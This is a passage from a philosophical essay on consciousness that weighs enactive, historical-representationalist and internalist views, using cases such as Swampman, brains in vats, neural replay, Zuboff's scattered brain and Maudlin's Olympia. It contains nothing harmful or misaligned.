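A further objection is that even if a brain couldn't run without something like a body, the body might still be only a cause of experience. Cosmelli and Thompson say that if the brain processes needed for consciousness can't occur without the body, that is a reason to think the body is part of experience. But a cause can also be indispensable. Clark points out that a television picture changes with every change in the signal, but that this doesn't make the transmitter part of what produces the picture in the set.

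Clark also gives an example that seems to favour the enactive view. Perhaps a large orchestra can't play in a certain way without its conductor. The conductor still wouldn't be part of the sound, which consists of vibrations from the instruments, but is more plausibly part of the performance. Block thinks experience is like the sound, while Noë thinks it is like the performance. We can't infer which of them is right from the orchestra's need for a conductor.

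Cosmelli and Thompson's best answer is that nobody has a clear way to separate the causes of experience from its constituents. In a system whose parts all affect one another, it may be impossible to single out one part as decisive, and what people count as decisive depends on what they want to explain. This is a good reason to doubt Block's confidence that everything outside the brain is only a cause, and an equally good reason to doubt that the body is a constituent.

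### Correlates and speed

In a passage that Clark quotes, Prinz gives a more empirical argument against the enactive view. Researchers have never found cells outside the brain that change in step with what people experience. Every part of the body that we can feel has areas of the brain that represent it. Damage to those areas removes the feeling, but the feeling can survive damage to the body part itself, as in phantom limb pain.

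Thompson and Cosmelli answer that this evidence is about what makes one experience different from another. The people in these studies were already awake and conscious, so the studies don't show what made them conscious. This is true of many experiments on perception, but evidence about what makes someone conscious at all also points to the brain. Damage to a small area of the brain stem can put someone in a coma, but people can stay conscious after losing a limb or a kidney, or while a machine does the work of their lungs. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the brain stem keeps people conscious by regulating the body, through constant exchanges with hormones and the immune system. These connections exist, but the damage could also cause a coma by depriving the cortex of the brain stem's activating input.

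Clark's own argument is that the body may be too slow to be part of experience. He grants that some experiences may need a sequence of brain states that occurs only when the brain interacts with the body and the world. Noë suggests, for example, that rolling a liquid over the tongue may be the only way to produce the exact taste of a wine. Clark thinks the tongue and the wine would still be only causes if experience depends on events too fast for them to take part in. On some theories, neurons in distant parts of the cortex have to fire in step to within a few thousandths of a second, perhaps to combine information about one object. The body outside the nervous system can't keep up, because muscles and limbs have mass, but its slow signals can trigger the fast activity without being part of it. Clark compares the body to a wall that lets through the bass from a hi-fi in the next room but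 muffles the treble.

Thompson and Cosmelli give Clark three answers. The first is that the body isn't always slow, because light passes through the eye and sets off activity in the first visual areas long before the brain has built up coordinated activity. This does little to answer Clark, who is mainly concerned with muscles and movement. The second is that he has shown at most that fast brain activity is *necessary* for perceiving, which the enactive view accepts. The third is that being awake is a slowly changing condition, so an argument about fast events doesn't show what being awake consists in.

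The last answer is the best, and it raises a problem for internalists. Like hormones, some of the chemicals that keep the cortex active work slowly compared with neurons firing in step. If being slow made something only a cause of experience, some brain stem activity would be only a cause too, but Byrne thinks that activity in the upper brain stem is probably a constituent. If slow processes in the brain can be constituents, Clark needs another reason to exclude hormones.

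Clark thinks the machinery of experience is probably all in the head, but he says this conclusion depends on theories about timing that might be wrong. He adds that it applies only to people as they are now, because a fast enough connection between a brain and a machine might one day extend the machinery beyond the skull.

### Signals from the organs

The body most plausibly contributes to being conscious through the work of keeping itself alive. Damasio thinks the brain continually maps the state of the body using signals from the muscles, the organs of balance and the internal organs. He thinks this map is the basis for the feeling of being someone to whom things happen. In Cosmelli and Thompson's account, the map involves groups of cells in the brain stem, the hypothalamus, and areas of the cortex that register the body. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gives the main role to the periaqueductal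 grey, a region of the midbrain where signals about emotion, attention and movement come together. Damasio and Panksepp both think that a constant, emotional sense of self underlies changing experiences and comes from regulating the body.

All these structures are in the brain, so an internalist can accept either theory. The map would be a constituent of experience, and the body would be what the map represents. Phantom limbs suggest that part of such a map can stay active after the body part it represents is gone. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that the brain and the organs regulate each other so closely that you can't change one without changing the other. But this repeats the argument about separability, and it leaves the same doubt about what is a cause and what is a constituent.

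They also cite brain scans in which some areas of the cortex were active at rest and became less active when people began a task. They think this fits the idea that a resting brain monitors the body. But these areas largely match the default-mode network, which stayed coordinated even in the isolated hemispheres that Bauer and colleagues studied. Activity in this network therefore isn't good evidence that the brain is monitoring the body.

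The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes a related theory that emotions are the brain's best guesses about what causes signals from the heart, lungs and gut. If so, the body matters a great deal to what emotions are normally about. But a brain can still guess when the signals are missing or misleading, so an internalist can accept this theory too.

Researchers have tested whether feeling depends on these signals by asking people who have lost some of them about their emotions. In the 1960s the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal cord injury himself, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. Many said they felt less fear and anger than before, and the change tended to be greater in men with higher injuries, which cut off signals from more of the body. But the men were comparing their feelings with memories from before the injury, and their lives had changed in many other ways. Later studies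 with comparison groups have generally found a smaller difference, or none.

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, so a fright no longer makes the heart race. People with the disease still have emotions, although there is some evidence that they feel them a little less strongly.

These studies suggest that the body's reactions may make some emotions stronger, but no participant had lost all signals from their organs. A spinal injury usually spares the vagus nerve, which runs from the organs to the brain stem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. Blood chemistry can affect feelings directly, as the breathlessness of the paralysed volunteers showed. Even a large loss of emotion wouldn't show that the body is a part of experience, because losing the signals also changes what the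 brain does.

### Whether a substitute or simulated body would do

Thompson and Cosmelli think a body could be made of something other than flesh if its functional organisation were like ours. Cosmelli and Thompson set two conditions for such a body. The brain and body together must regulate the flow of matter and energy through themselves, so that they keep themselves going. They must also regulate their own sensing and acting in the outside world. On this view, a human brain could be conscious in a machine body if the two together met these conditions.

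The second condition is too demanding if read strictly. Before the completely locked-in man learned to spell, he had no way to act on the world, but he was already trying to follow instructions. To count him as conscious then, enactivists have to either treat the regulation of his heart, hormones and other organs as enough, or count abilities he would have if his nerves worked.

Suppose a living brain had real life support but only a virtual body, with a computer supplying the signals from its eyes and limbs. Thompson and Cosmelli say that the sense organs and limbs can be artificial but must be real, because in practice no computer could produce the right signals quickly enough. If one could, the brain would receive the same signals as it would from a real body, and its life support would still respond to it, so the argument from the vat would give little reason to deny that the brain was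 conscious.

A *simulated* brain in a simulated body is a harder case. The simulated lungs take in no air, and the simulated heart pumps no blood. The computer uses electricity, but the simulated body doesn't regulate that supply or keep the computer in working order. So if the first condition requires real matter and energy, no ordinary simulation meets it, even one that includes a body. But if only the organisation of a living body matters, a detailed enough simulation might have it. Someone who held the enactive view could then accept that a simulation of both brain and body might be conscious.

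## Whether surroundings and history fix what an experience is like

On the enactive view, experience depends on the living body as well as the brain. Another objection to line 2 is that experience depends partly on the past. Some philosophers think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that what it represents depends on the history of the subject or its species. Two people with identical brains and bodies could then have different experiences because of events long ago. Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan are the best-known defenders of such views.

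### From representation to history

The argument has three premises:

- R1. What an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents.
- R2. What an experience represents depends partly on the history of the subject or its species.
- R3. Two subjects in the same brain state can have histories that differ in the relevant way.

If all three are true, two subjects in the same brain state can differ in experience. Write $H(x)$ for the history of a subject $x$. The first two premises then give

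$$E(x) = r(B(x), H(x))$$

The third claim is hard to dispute, because different histories can lead to the same brain state. Line 2 therefore can't hold here in the way it could have if brain and body always changed together.

An experience represents something when it presents the world as being a certain way, whether or not the world is that way. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske defends R1 in full, the claim that the properties an experience represents things as having determine what the experience is like.

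After-images give one reason to believe this. Suppose a red flashbulb goes off and you see a green patch on the wall. Nothing on the wall or in your brain is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) explains that the patch therefore seems to be non-physical. Representationalists avoid this conclusion by saying your experience represents a green patch that doesn't exist, much as someone can believe in a ghost that doesn't exist.

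Representing something isn't enough for experience, since the word *red* on a blackboard represents red and the blackboard feels nothing. Dretske, Tye and Lycan therefore add conditions, for example that the representation must come from a sensory system. Pain is harder for them to explain. A headache may represent a disturbance in the head, but people mostly notice that it is awful. Lycan replies that morphine can take away the awfulness and leave the throbbing. He thinks the throbbing is what the pain represents, while the awfulness consists in things like wanting the pain to stop. This answer is sensible, but accepting it means dropping the word "entirely" from R1.

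Instruments illustrate R2 most easily. Suppose engineers install one of two identical dials as a fuel gauge and the other as a thermometer. When both needles point to the middle, one represents a half-full tank and the other a temperature. If the wires come loose, the dials are still a fuel gauge and a thermometer, though broken, because each still has the purpose someone gave it. Dretske thinks evolution gives brain states their purposes in a similar way. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* summarises Dretske's view as the claim that mental facts are facts about representation, and that facts about representation are facts about which states have the function of carrying which information.

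On Tye's similar account, a brain state represents roundness if it *tracks* roundness, meaning that round things would cause it if the senses were working as they evolved to, in the kind of environment they evolved for.

Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, thinks the evidence favours internalism, but he also sets out what he considers the best argument for externalism, which he calls the spatial argument. Suppose you see a tomato against a white background. You couldn't have exactly this experience without seeming to see something round, so something must explain why you represent roundness rather than, say, squareness. If the explanation is only that your neurons are firing in a certain pattern, the link seems arbitrary, since the pattern isn't round and might have had some other cause. The link makes sense if the explanation is that round things normally cause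 the pattern, so externalists conclude that the experience depends on more than the brain. They extend the argument to colour because the red seems to fill the same region as the round shape, and it would be odd if the two needed different explanations.

Some philosophers accept that experiences represent things but reject R2. David Chalmers and Terence Horgan think the brain alone can determine the colours and shapes in an experience, although thoughts about a particular person or about water may depend on the thinker's surroundings.

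### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy.

Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise these friends, because he had never met them. He also thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, and his words would mean nothing, at least until he had spent some time dealing with the world. These claims leave open whether Swampman would feel anything if he burned his hand.

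Millikan (2014) points out in *On Swampkinds* that Swampman lacks both a personal past, which concerned Davidson, and an evolutionary one, which is her main concern. She argues that nothing in Swampman's head is there *for* forming beliefs or spotting contradictions, so he can't use his brain correctly or incorrectly. She infers that he doesn't think truly or falsely, and therefore doesn't think. In the same way, she says, an organ that focuses light for no purpose isn't an eye. But even if *eye* and *thinking* refer only to things with a purpose, *pain* may not, so her argument doesn't show that Swampman has no experiences.

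Dretske concludes that Swampman has no experiences, even if he screams. He compares Swampman to a car that lightning has assembled by chance. The needle on the car's fuel gauge isn't supposed to indicate anything, so its reading can't be right or wrong. On Dretske's view, experience consists in states with the function of carrying information, and Swampman has no such states.

Lycan agrees that physical duplicates can differ in the qualities they experience, such as redness. But he distinguishes redness from what it is like to experience it, which he thinks involves a further, introspective way of representing one's own state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this way of representing may depend only on what is inside the head. Lycan's position therefore threatens line 2 less than Dretske's does, because line 2 is about what experiences are like.

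Most people find it very hard to believe that Swampman feels nothing. But nobody could find out whether he does by asking him, because he would give exactly the answers Davidson would have given. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, lists the Swampman case among the main objections to explaining representation by a history of selection.

### Which history matters

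Block's example of Inverted Earth clarifies how the past is supposed to matter. On this planet everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow. Scientists take you there while you are unconscious and fit you with lenses that swap the colours back. Your brain responds to the sky as it always did, and the sky looks blue.

After you have lived there for many years, yellow things usually cause the brain state that blue things used to cause. If recent causes fix what a state represents, it now represents yellow. R1 then implies that the sky looks yellow to you, although you have noticed no change. According to some externalists, memory wouldn't reveal the change, because what your memories represent would have shifted too. Dretske avoids this result because he holds that your brain state still has the function it acquired from your ancestors on Earth.

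An appeal to ancestors does not work for Swampman, however. *Inverted Earth* (2009) reports Block's point that Swampman could travel to Inverted Earth too, which brings the problem back. Tye responded by seeking an account of good conditions for perceiving that would cover both ordinary people and their swamp duplicates. He also saw a difficulty in saying that the traveller's experience changes. The change would presumably be gradual, but it is hard to imagine blue gradually turning into yellow without passing through green or some other colour.

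Pautz notes that Block's original argument assumes that the same brain state always brings the same experience. An externalist can reject this assumption and say that the sky does come to look yellow. The example doesn't refute this reply, but an externalist who gives it must accept that the experience changes while the brain state stays the same.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

A brain in a vat may be missing more than Swampman is, depending on how it got there:

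| | Evolved ancestors | Personal past in the world | Contact with the world now |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | No | No | Yes |
| Human brain raised in a vat | Yes | No | No |
| Brain formed in a vat by chance | No | No | No |

Pautz's example is the brain in the last row, a version of Block's chance brain. It has no eyes and cannot move anything, but for five minutes it is in whatever neural state internalists think is enough for your experience of the tomato. Internalists therefore have to say that it has that experience.

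Dretske and Tye say the brain has no experience at all, because it isn't tracking anything and nothing counts as normal conditions for it. One might reply that its state would track roundness if someone connected the brain to a human body. But with other connections the same state would track triangles, or patterns of bits in a computer, and nothing in the brain's past makes one set of connections the right one.

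A human brain raised in a vat is a different case, although people often confuse the two. Its visual cortex has the same evolutionary history as yours. If evolution gives brain states their functions, some of this brain's states may have the function of indicating round things, even though it has never encountered one, just as a fuel gauge is still a fuel gauge before anyone connects it. Dretske's view therefore seems to allow this brain to have visual experiences. If only its personal history mattered, it would have none, or would have experiences of whatever in the machinery regularly affected it.

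Tye has suggested that he could know just by thinking about it that the chance brain would have no experience. Pautz objects that we can never work out whether something has experiences just by thinking about a purely physical description of it. The objection is good, and it also applies to people who are sure that Swampman would be in pain. Both cases clarify what each theory implies, but people's reactions to them are weak evidence about which theory is true.

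### Matching hallucinations

Internalists have often argued from hallucinations. Suppose you see a tomato, and the next day neuroscientists put your brain in exactly the same state with no tomato in the room. You would presumably have a hallucination that matched the first experience. If they could switch between the tomato and the stimulation every few seconds without altering your brain activity, you wouldn't notice the switches. The natural conclusion is that the tomato caused the first experience but wasn't part of it.

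This is a good argument against naive realism, the view that when you see a tomato, the tomato itself is part of your experience. Naive realists such as M. G. F. Martin can reply that two experiences may differ in kind even if the person having them can't tell them apart. But they then have to explain why the hallucination seems just like seeing a tomato. If the brain state explains that, it is less clear what the tomato adds to the experience of seeing it.

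The argument is much weaker against Dretske and Tye, who can agree that the hallucination and the perception are alike. Both involve a brain state that round, red things would cause under normal conditions, so both represent something round and red. The neuroscientists removed the tomato but not your past. To test whether history matters, they would have to produce the same state in a brain without that history and find out what it experienced, but they couldn't rely on anything such a brain reported. The flashes that surgeons produce by stimulating the cortex don't test the role of history either, because their patients had been seeing for years.

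### Why blue looks more like purple than green

Pautz thinks internalists have a better argument, which compares the structure of experience with the structure of the things people perceive. Look at something blue, then something purple, then something green. The blue looks more like the purple than like the green. If $d_E$ is how different two colours look, then

$$d_E(\text{blue}, \text{purple}) < d_E(\text{blue}, \text{green})$$

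On Dretske and Tye's view, the colour you represent is a physical property of the surface, namely its reflectance, or how much light it reflects at each wavelength. If what experiences are like comes entirely from the properties they represent, the reflectances should be similar in the same order. They aren't. The kind of reflectance that blue things have is, if anything, closer to that of green things than to that of purple things:

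$$d_R(\text{blue}, \text{purple}) > d_R(\text{blue}, \text{green})$$

Brain activity does reflect how similar experiences are to one another. Pautz cites research by Brouwer and Heeger on V4, an area of the visual cortex, which found that colours that look similar produce similar patterns of activity there. Arranged by similarity, the patterns form a circle like the colour wheel. The pattern for blue is closer to the pattern for purple than to the one for green, just as blue looks more like purple than like green.

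Other senses show the same mismatch. Smells that seem similar often come from dissimilar chemicals, and patterns in the olfactory system match people's judgements of similarity better than the chemicals' similarity does. Perceived loudness isn't proportional to a sound's physical intensity.

This evidence is stronger than the observation that different experiences go with different brain states. Externalists expect that too, since the brain has to respond differently to different things in order to track them. This evidence is a problem for externalists because the similarities between experiences match similarities in the brain better than similarities between the objects experienced.

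Externalists can answer that vision misleads us about how similar colours are, or that the colours we represent are some other physical property. But on the first answer, if a state represents only what it tracks, it is hard to see how it could represent blue as more like purple than it is. The second answer would need a physical property with the right structure, for smells and sounds as well as colours.

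The evidence still doesn't establish line 2. It counts against the view that what an experience is like comes *entirely* from what it tracks, but it doesn't rule out a mixed view on which the brain fixes how similar your colour experiences are to each other, while whether you have experiences at all depends on your history. Brouwer and Heeger could hardly have tested this mixed view, because everyone they scanned had a history.

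### How a brain could represent a shape it never met

The spatial argument also raises a problem for internalists, which Pautz develops at length. If the chance brain has your experience of the tomato, it has an experience as of something round, which is accurate only if something round is there. Nothing round is there, so the brain is, in Block's word, "tricked". Internalists must then explain what connects the brain to roundness, since nothing inside it needs to be round and it has never interacted with anything outside itself.

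The connection can't be tracking, and it can't be behaviour either. A person who sees a tomato is disposed to reach for it with their hand shaped to grasp it, but a brain without a body isn't disposed to reach for anything.

An internalist could try to define the connection with a long list that pairs one neural state with roundness, another with squareness, another with moving left, and so on. Pautz objects that creatures with different brains might represent properties that aren't on the list. He also argues that many lists with the same pairings for humans would have different pairings for an alien, and that nothing would make one of them correct. There would then be no fact about whether the alien was experiencing shapes or something quite unlike them.

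David Papineau rejects the starting point instead. He thinks the experience of a tomato has an internal feature, which we might call visual roundness, that isn't the roundness of tomatoes and doesn't by itself represent it. This removes the problem, because the brain can have the experience without being related to a shape it has never encountered. But then it is unclear why the chance brain's experience counts as mistaken.

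Chalmers accepts that the experience represents roundness but doubts that anything in the physical world has the roundness we seem to see. He thinks modern physics may show that tomatoes have only some much stranger property that makes it true to call them round. If he is right, the spatial argument fails, because nobody tracks the roundness presented in experience. However, we still don't know how a brain state represents that roundness.

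Pautz suggests that representing a shape in experience is a basic relation, which we can't define in terms of tracking or anything else physical. On this view, a brain stands in this relation to roundness because it is in a certain neural state, just as an apple is coloured because it is red. Physicalists can accept this if they accept that mental facts can depend on physical facts without being identical to them. But the view needs many unexplained principles linking particular neural patterns to particular shapes, and it has to treat some brain states as special in a way that no state of a car engine is. Pautz hopes these principles will seem less arbitrary if neuroscientists find a general rule for reading shapes off brain activity.

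Internalists who think tomatoes really are round must also explain why the shapes the brain produces in experience match the shapes of things. A natural answer is that animals whose experiences didn't match their surroundings were less likely to survive. Evolution would then help cause our experiences to be accurate without being part of the experiences themselves.

### Copied brains and brains built from nothing

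These views have different implications for simulations. Suppose engineers scan a living woman's brain and run a simulation of it. In another laboratory, a random number generator happens to fill a computer's memory with exactly the same values, and the same program runs on them. The two simulations are internally identical, so an internalist must say that either both have her experience or neither does.

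On a historical view, the two simulations might differ. The random one matches the woman's brain by accident, like Swampman, while the scanned one was copied from her brain, whose states had functions. Its memory of her daughter would trace back through the scan to the actual daughter. Historical theorists could reasonably say that copying passes on these functions, as it does when an organism copies its genes. They could also deny this if they thought that only living things inherit such functions.

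Most brain models that people might build "from nothing" would have more history than the random one. Their designers would intend some states to stand for shapes or sounds, and that may be enough to give those states a function, just as a designer's intention gives a fuel gauge its function. A model that learned from a camera would also have its own past. On these theories, a model doesn't need neurons, but matching a brain's internal organisation is not enough by itself. If they are right, the feature $F$ in line 3 has to include where that organisation came from.

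## What a brain state is: a snapshot, a sequence or a causal process

Line 2 of the argument is about two subjects in the same brain state, but it includes no criterion for when two brain states are the same. Suppose a surgeon's equipment made every neuron in your brain fire exactly as it did when you last tasted coffee. This time the equipment, rather than other neurons, would be making each neuron fire. Internalists have to decide whether this counts as the same brain state, and their answer affects what a computer would have to copy.

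### A model neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model, reduces a neuron to one changing number, the voltage across its membrane:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage at time $t$, and $dV/dt$ is how fast it is changing. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage the neuron settles at when it has no input. $I(t)$ is the current flowing in at time $t$, and $R$ is the resistance of the membrane, so $R\,I$ is how far above rest a steady current would eventually push the voltage. A larger time constant $\tau$ means the voltage changes more slowly. The term $-(V - V_{\text{rest}})$ is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When $V$ reaches a threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, the neuron fires, which sends current into the neurons it connects to, and $V$ drops to a reset value $V_{\text{reset}}$.

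A *snapshot* of this neuron is its voltage at one instant. A *sequence* is its voltage at every instant over some period. A *causal process* is a sequence in which the leak and the incoming current produce each voltage from the one before, as the equation describes. In a brain, most of that current comes from other neurons, so the neurons in a causal process change one another's voltages.

### Recording and replaying three neurons

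Suppose there are three such neurons, A, B and C, with voltages measured in millivolts above rest. Each time step is just long enough for half of a neuron's voltage to leak away. The neuron adds the voltage from its inputs to what remains. If the total reaches 10 millivolts, the neuron fires and starts the next step from zero.

While a lamp is on, a light sensor adds 8 to A at every step. When A fires, it adds 12 to B and 8 to C one step later. When B fires, it adds 8 to C one step later. So, unless C has just fired,

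$$V_C(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}V_C(t) + 8\,s_A(t) + 8\,s_B(t)$$

where $s_A(t)$ is 1 if A fires at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for $s_B(t)$. If the lamp is on for two steps, the neurons do this:

| Step | Lamp | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | on | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | on | 12, fires | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | off | 0 | 12, fires | 8 |
| 4 | off | 0 | 0 | 12, fires |
| 5 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

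A's firing makes B fire and leaves C at 8. One step later, C has dropped by half to 4, but B's firing adds 8, so C reaches 12 and fires too.

A device can now play back these recorded numbers by setting each neuron to its recorded voltage at every step, regardless of the neuron's inputs, while the lamp stays off. The sequence is identical, but A's firing no longer causes B to fire. Cutting the link from B to C shows the difference. In the original run, C would then have reached 8, sunk to 4 and never fired. During the playback, C fires at the same step with or without the link.

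A snapshot contains less information than a sequence or a causal process. The voltages are the same at steps 0 and 5, so a snapshot at step 5 doesn't show that all three neurons have fired in between. After step 1, A could fire or its voltage could fall back to 4, depending on the lamp, and the voltages at step 1 are the same in both cases.

### Replaying a whole brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine a woman who sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every time any neuron in her brain fires. They then imagine a series of changes to her brain. The reader starts from the hypothesis that this firing causes her experience, and has to decide after each change whether she still sees green.

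The equipment first plays the recording back into the same neurons. It uses a voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects whatever current a neuron needs to match a target voltage. Researchers have done this with a single nerve fibre in a squid, and the next fibre responded almost exactly as it had to the natural signal. The replay makes the woman's motor neurons fire, so she presses the button again, but the press is no longer evidence that she sees anything. If she doesn't see green, the same firing has occurred without the same experience, and the hypothesis is false.

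Suppose she does. The experimenters then block all the synapses between her neurons, using receptors that close when light falls on them. Her neurons fire exactly as before, since the replay was already controlling them. Anyone who thinks the experience now stops has to say that chemical events at the synapses matter even when they make no difference to which neurons fire.

Surgeons then cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both pieces, first with the cortex in place and then with it some distance away. If blocking the synapses made no difference, it is hard to see why cutting them or moving the pieces apart would. But further cuts would eventually leave scattered neurons, each firing at the right moment, and anyone who still accepts the hypothesis has to say that these cells see green.

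Gidon and colleagues think that several leading theories, including global workspace theory, give no reason to think the experience ever stops. Defenders of theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field can say that it stops when surgeons move the visual cortex, because this changes the field. Integrated information theory implies that it stops as soon as the replay begins. Defenders of other theories could add a requirement that neurons affect one another, but Gidon and colleagues suspect this would be an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious. The requirement seems less ad hoc for global workspace theory, because broadcasting information to other areas plausibly means affecting what they do, and in the replay no area affects any other.

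They also ask why a brain should differ from a heart, which would still pump blood if you replayed the activity of every muscle cell, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. One answer is that pumping depends only on the muscle's contractions, which the replay preserves, while experience may also depend on the cells affecting one another. Similarly, playing two recorded voices in turn reproduces the sound of a conversation, but neither speaker is answering the other.

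Gidon and colleagues believe that a real replay could settle the question, but it is hard to see how, since the replay also controls anything the woman says. Asking her afterwards may not help either, because the forced firing might leave the same memory as the original firing. Visual implants, which they also discuss, are more promising. Electrodes in the visual cortex let some blind people see flashes and even colours, which they can report freely because the implant doesn't control the rest of the brain. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, stimulating increasingly large areas might eventually make vision worse. That would be some evidence for the requirement, although crude stimulation could impair vision for other reasons.

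### Zuboff's scattered brain

The replay is an updated version of a story in Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), about a rich young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath and stimulate it in the patterns that pleasant experiences would produce. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two.

The friends consider joining the halves with wires or by radio, but signals would take too long to cross. One of them realizes that they know in advance which impulses each half should receive from the other, so they can fit each half with a cartridge programmed to deliver those impulses on time. The halves then no longer need to communicate and can go to different laboratories. A worried colleague called Cassander asks whether an experience might require the halves to be close together or to affect each other. The others reply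 that nothing in either half could register the difference.

Ten centuries later, each of the man's neurons has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. One attendant, Spoilar, notices that people replace worn-out neurons with others of the same type, and that nobody cares where a neuron is. So one neuron could stand in for every neuron of its type. If timing doesn't matter either, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Another Spoilar notices that the attendants' own heads already contain all the firings the programme requires. If connections don't matter, those firings already give the man his experiences, and the baths are unnecessary.

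The theory in the story then undermines its own basis. If stray firings in unrelated heads are enough for any experience, the scientists' own experiences might be nothing more than such firings. These include the experiences in which they learned about brains, so they no longer have good reason to believe the physiology they started from. Zuboff's characters could have avoided this problem by agreeing with Cassander that some of the relations between neurons matter.

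The last steps of Zuboff's story depend on dropping timing as well as the connections between neurons. Someone who thinks only the sequence matters can still require the firings to happen in the right order, as the attendants do for a while. But billions of neurons fire in any crowd, so one could pick out firings that match any brain's sequence, and they would be related only by having been picked out.

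Maudlin thinks the story is a problem only for a crude idea of a pattern of neural activity. He identifies each neuron in the pattern by its role, meaning what makes it fire and what it makes fire in turn. If a surgeon swapped two of your neurons, each would have to fire when the other used to for the pattern to stay the same. Scattered neurons on cartridges have no such roles, so they don't have the pattern.

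### A clamp that does nothing

Maudlin's answer is the natural one, but it leaves open what it takes for one neuron to drive another. One intuitive account is that A drives B if B wouldn't have fired without A. Experience would then depend partly on what *would* have happened, including how the brain would have responded to inputs it never received.

In a follow-up paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) constructed an example that makes this look strange. They used NEURON, a program for simulating nerve cells, to model a visual cortex of five cells and two input nodes. Each cell received signals from three of the others. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five cells fire, while red or blue light switched on only one node and made just one cell fire. Nobody supposes that these five cells see anything, so they stand in for whatever computation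 the reader thinks is enough for seeing green.

They then replayed the recording of green light in two ways. The first method overwrote each cell's voltage regardless of what the other cells were doing. The second worked like a real voltage clamp, continuously measuring each cell's voltage and injecting current only when the voltage started to differ from the recording. In darkness, this clamp supplied exactly the current that the two input nodes would have supplied. Under red light, it supplied only the current missing from one node.

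The three-neuron example works in the same way. With the lamp off, a correcting clamp would have to add 8 to A at steps 1 and 2. After that it would add nothing, because A would make B fire, and A and B together would make C fire. So neurons can still drive one another during a replay if the clamp corrects them, but not if it overwrites them.

Under green light, the clamp injected no current because the cells' activity already matched the recording. The cells drove one another just as they had without the clamp. But the clamp would have prevented any other response, so all five cells would still have fired if the light had been red.

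If experience depends on the computation, and the computation includes how the cells would respond to other inputs, then turning on the clamp changes or ends the experience without changing anything the cells do. *Does neural computation feel like something?* treats this as a serious problem for computational functionalism. The clamp leaves the cells' activity exactly the same only in a system without noise. In a living brain, molecules jostle differently each time, so the clamp would always have small deviations to correct. That doesn't help computational functionalists much, because their view also covers computers, where a run can repeat exactly.

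### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin had made a similar argument in 1989 with an imaginary machine. He supposes that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a toothache. Klara, a Turing machine, runs the program by reading and changing symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that, in this run, the machine visits them from left to right.

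He then replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as she would have done. The arm doesn't respond to what is in the troughs and would do the same whatever the input was, so it isn't carrying out any interesting computation.

To restore the computation, Maudlin puts a float in every trough and connects it by a chain to a stopped copy of Klara. If the water in a trough is at the wrong level for this run, the float moves and releases the copy, which takes over from the arm. The whole machine, Olympia, now does what the program requires for every input. But on the original input, no float moves, so no copy starts.

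A computational theory implies that Olympia has a toothache and that the arm alone doesn't, yet the same events happen during both runs. Maudlin finds it incredible that machinery which never moves could make the difference. He supposes that someone slips a strip of metal between the stopped gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The copies would now jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and by the theory the toothache should vanish. If the chains slowly rusted instead, the toothache should be gone on the first run after they became too weak to pull, although every visible event would be the same.

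Maudlin rejects the possible reply that a difference in what a system could have done is itself a difference in what is physically happening in it. In a pinball machine, he argues, removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where the ball would have gone after a different launch, but not what happens on this one. He adds that neuroscientists who recorded identical firing in a brain on two occasions would not worry that an unused synapse had broken in between and left the person unconscious.

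Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that the argument also doesn't rely on the claim that any complicated object runs every program. Maudlin grants that a machine needs the right possible responses to count as running a program. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations* (1993), objects that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Given that distinction, a computationalist could require certain steps as well as the right possible responses. Olympia would fail this requirement because her arm takes none of Klara's internal steps.

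Maudlin thinks properties such as intelligence may depend partly on what a system would do in other circumstances, because being intelligent partly means being able to cope with problems besides the one it is solving. It is harder to think that a toothache depends on what a system would do, because the pain is wholly present while it is felt.

### Bishop against Chalmers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the requirements for running a program are much too easy to meet. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and one can label these with the successive states of any program that has no input. Chalmers replied that this kind of structure is trivial and that a clock with a dial would also have it. To run a program that takes input, a system must also be one that would have gone through other states if it had received other inputs.

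In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) tries to show that this extra requirement can't matter to experience. He starts with a robot whose program, by assumption, makes it see red. A red square stays in front of its camera, so the program always takes the same route through its instructions. Bishop deletes the branches the program doesn't take, one at a time, until only one fixed series of steps remains. He never changes anything the robot uses, and it keeps reporting a red square.

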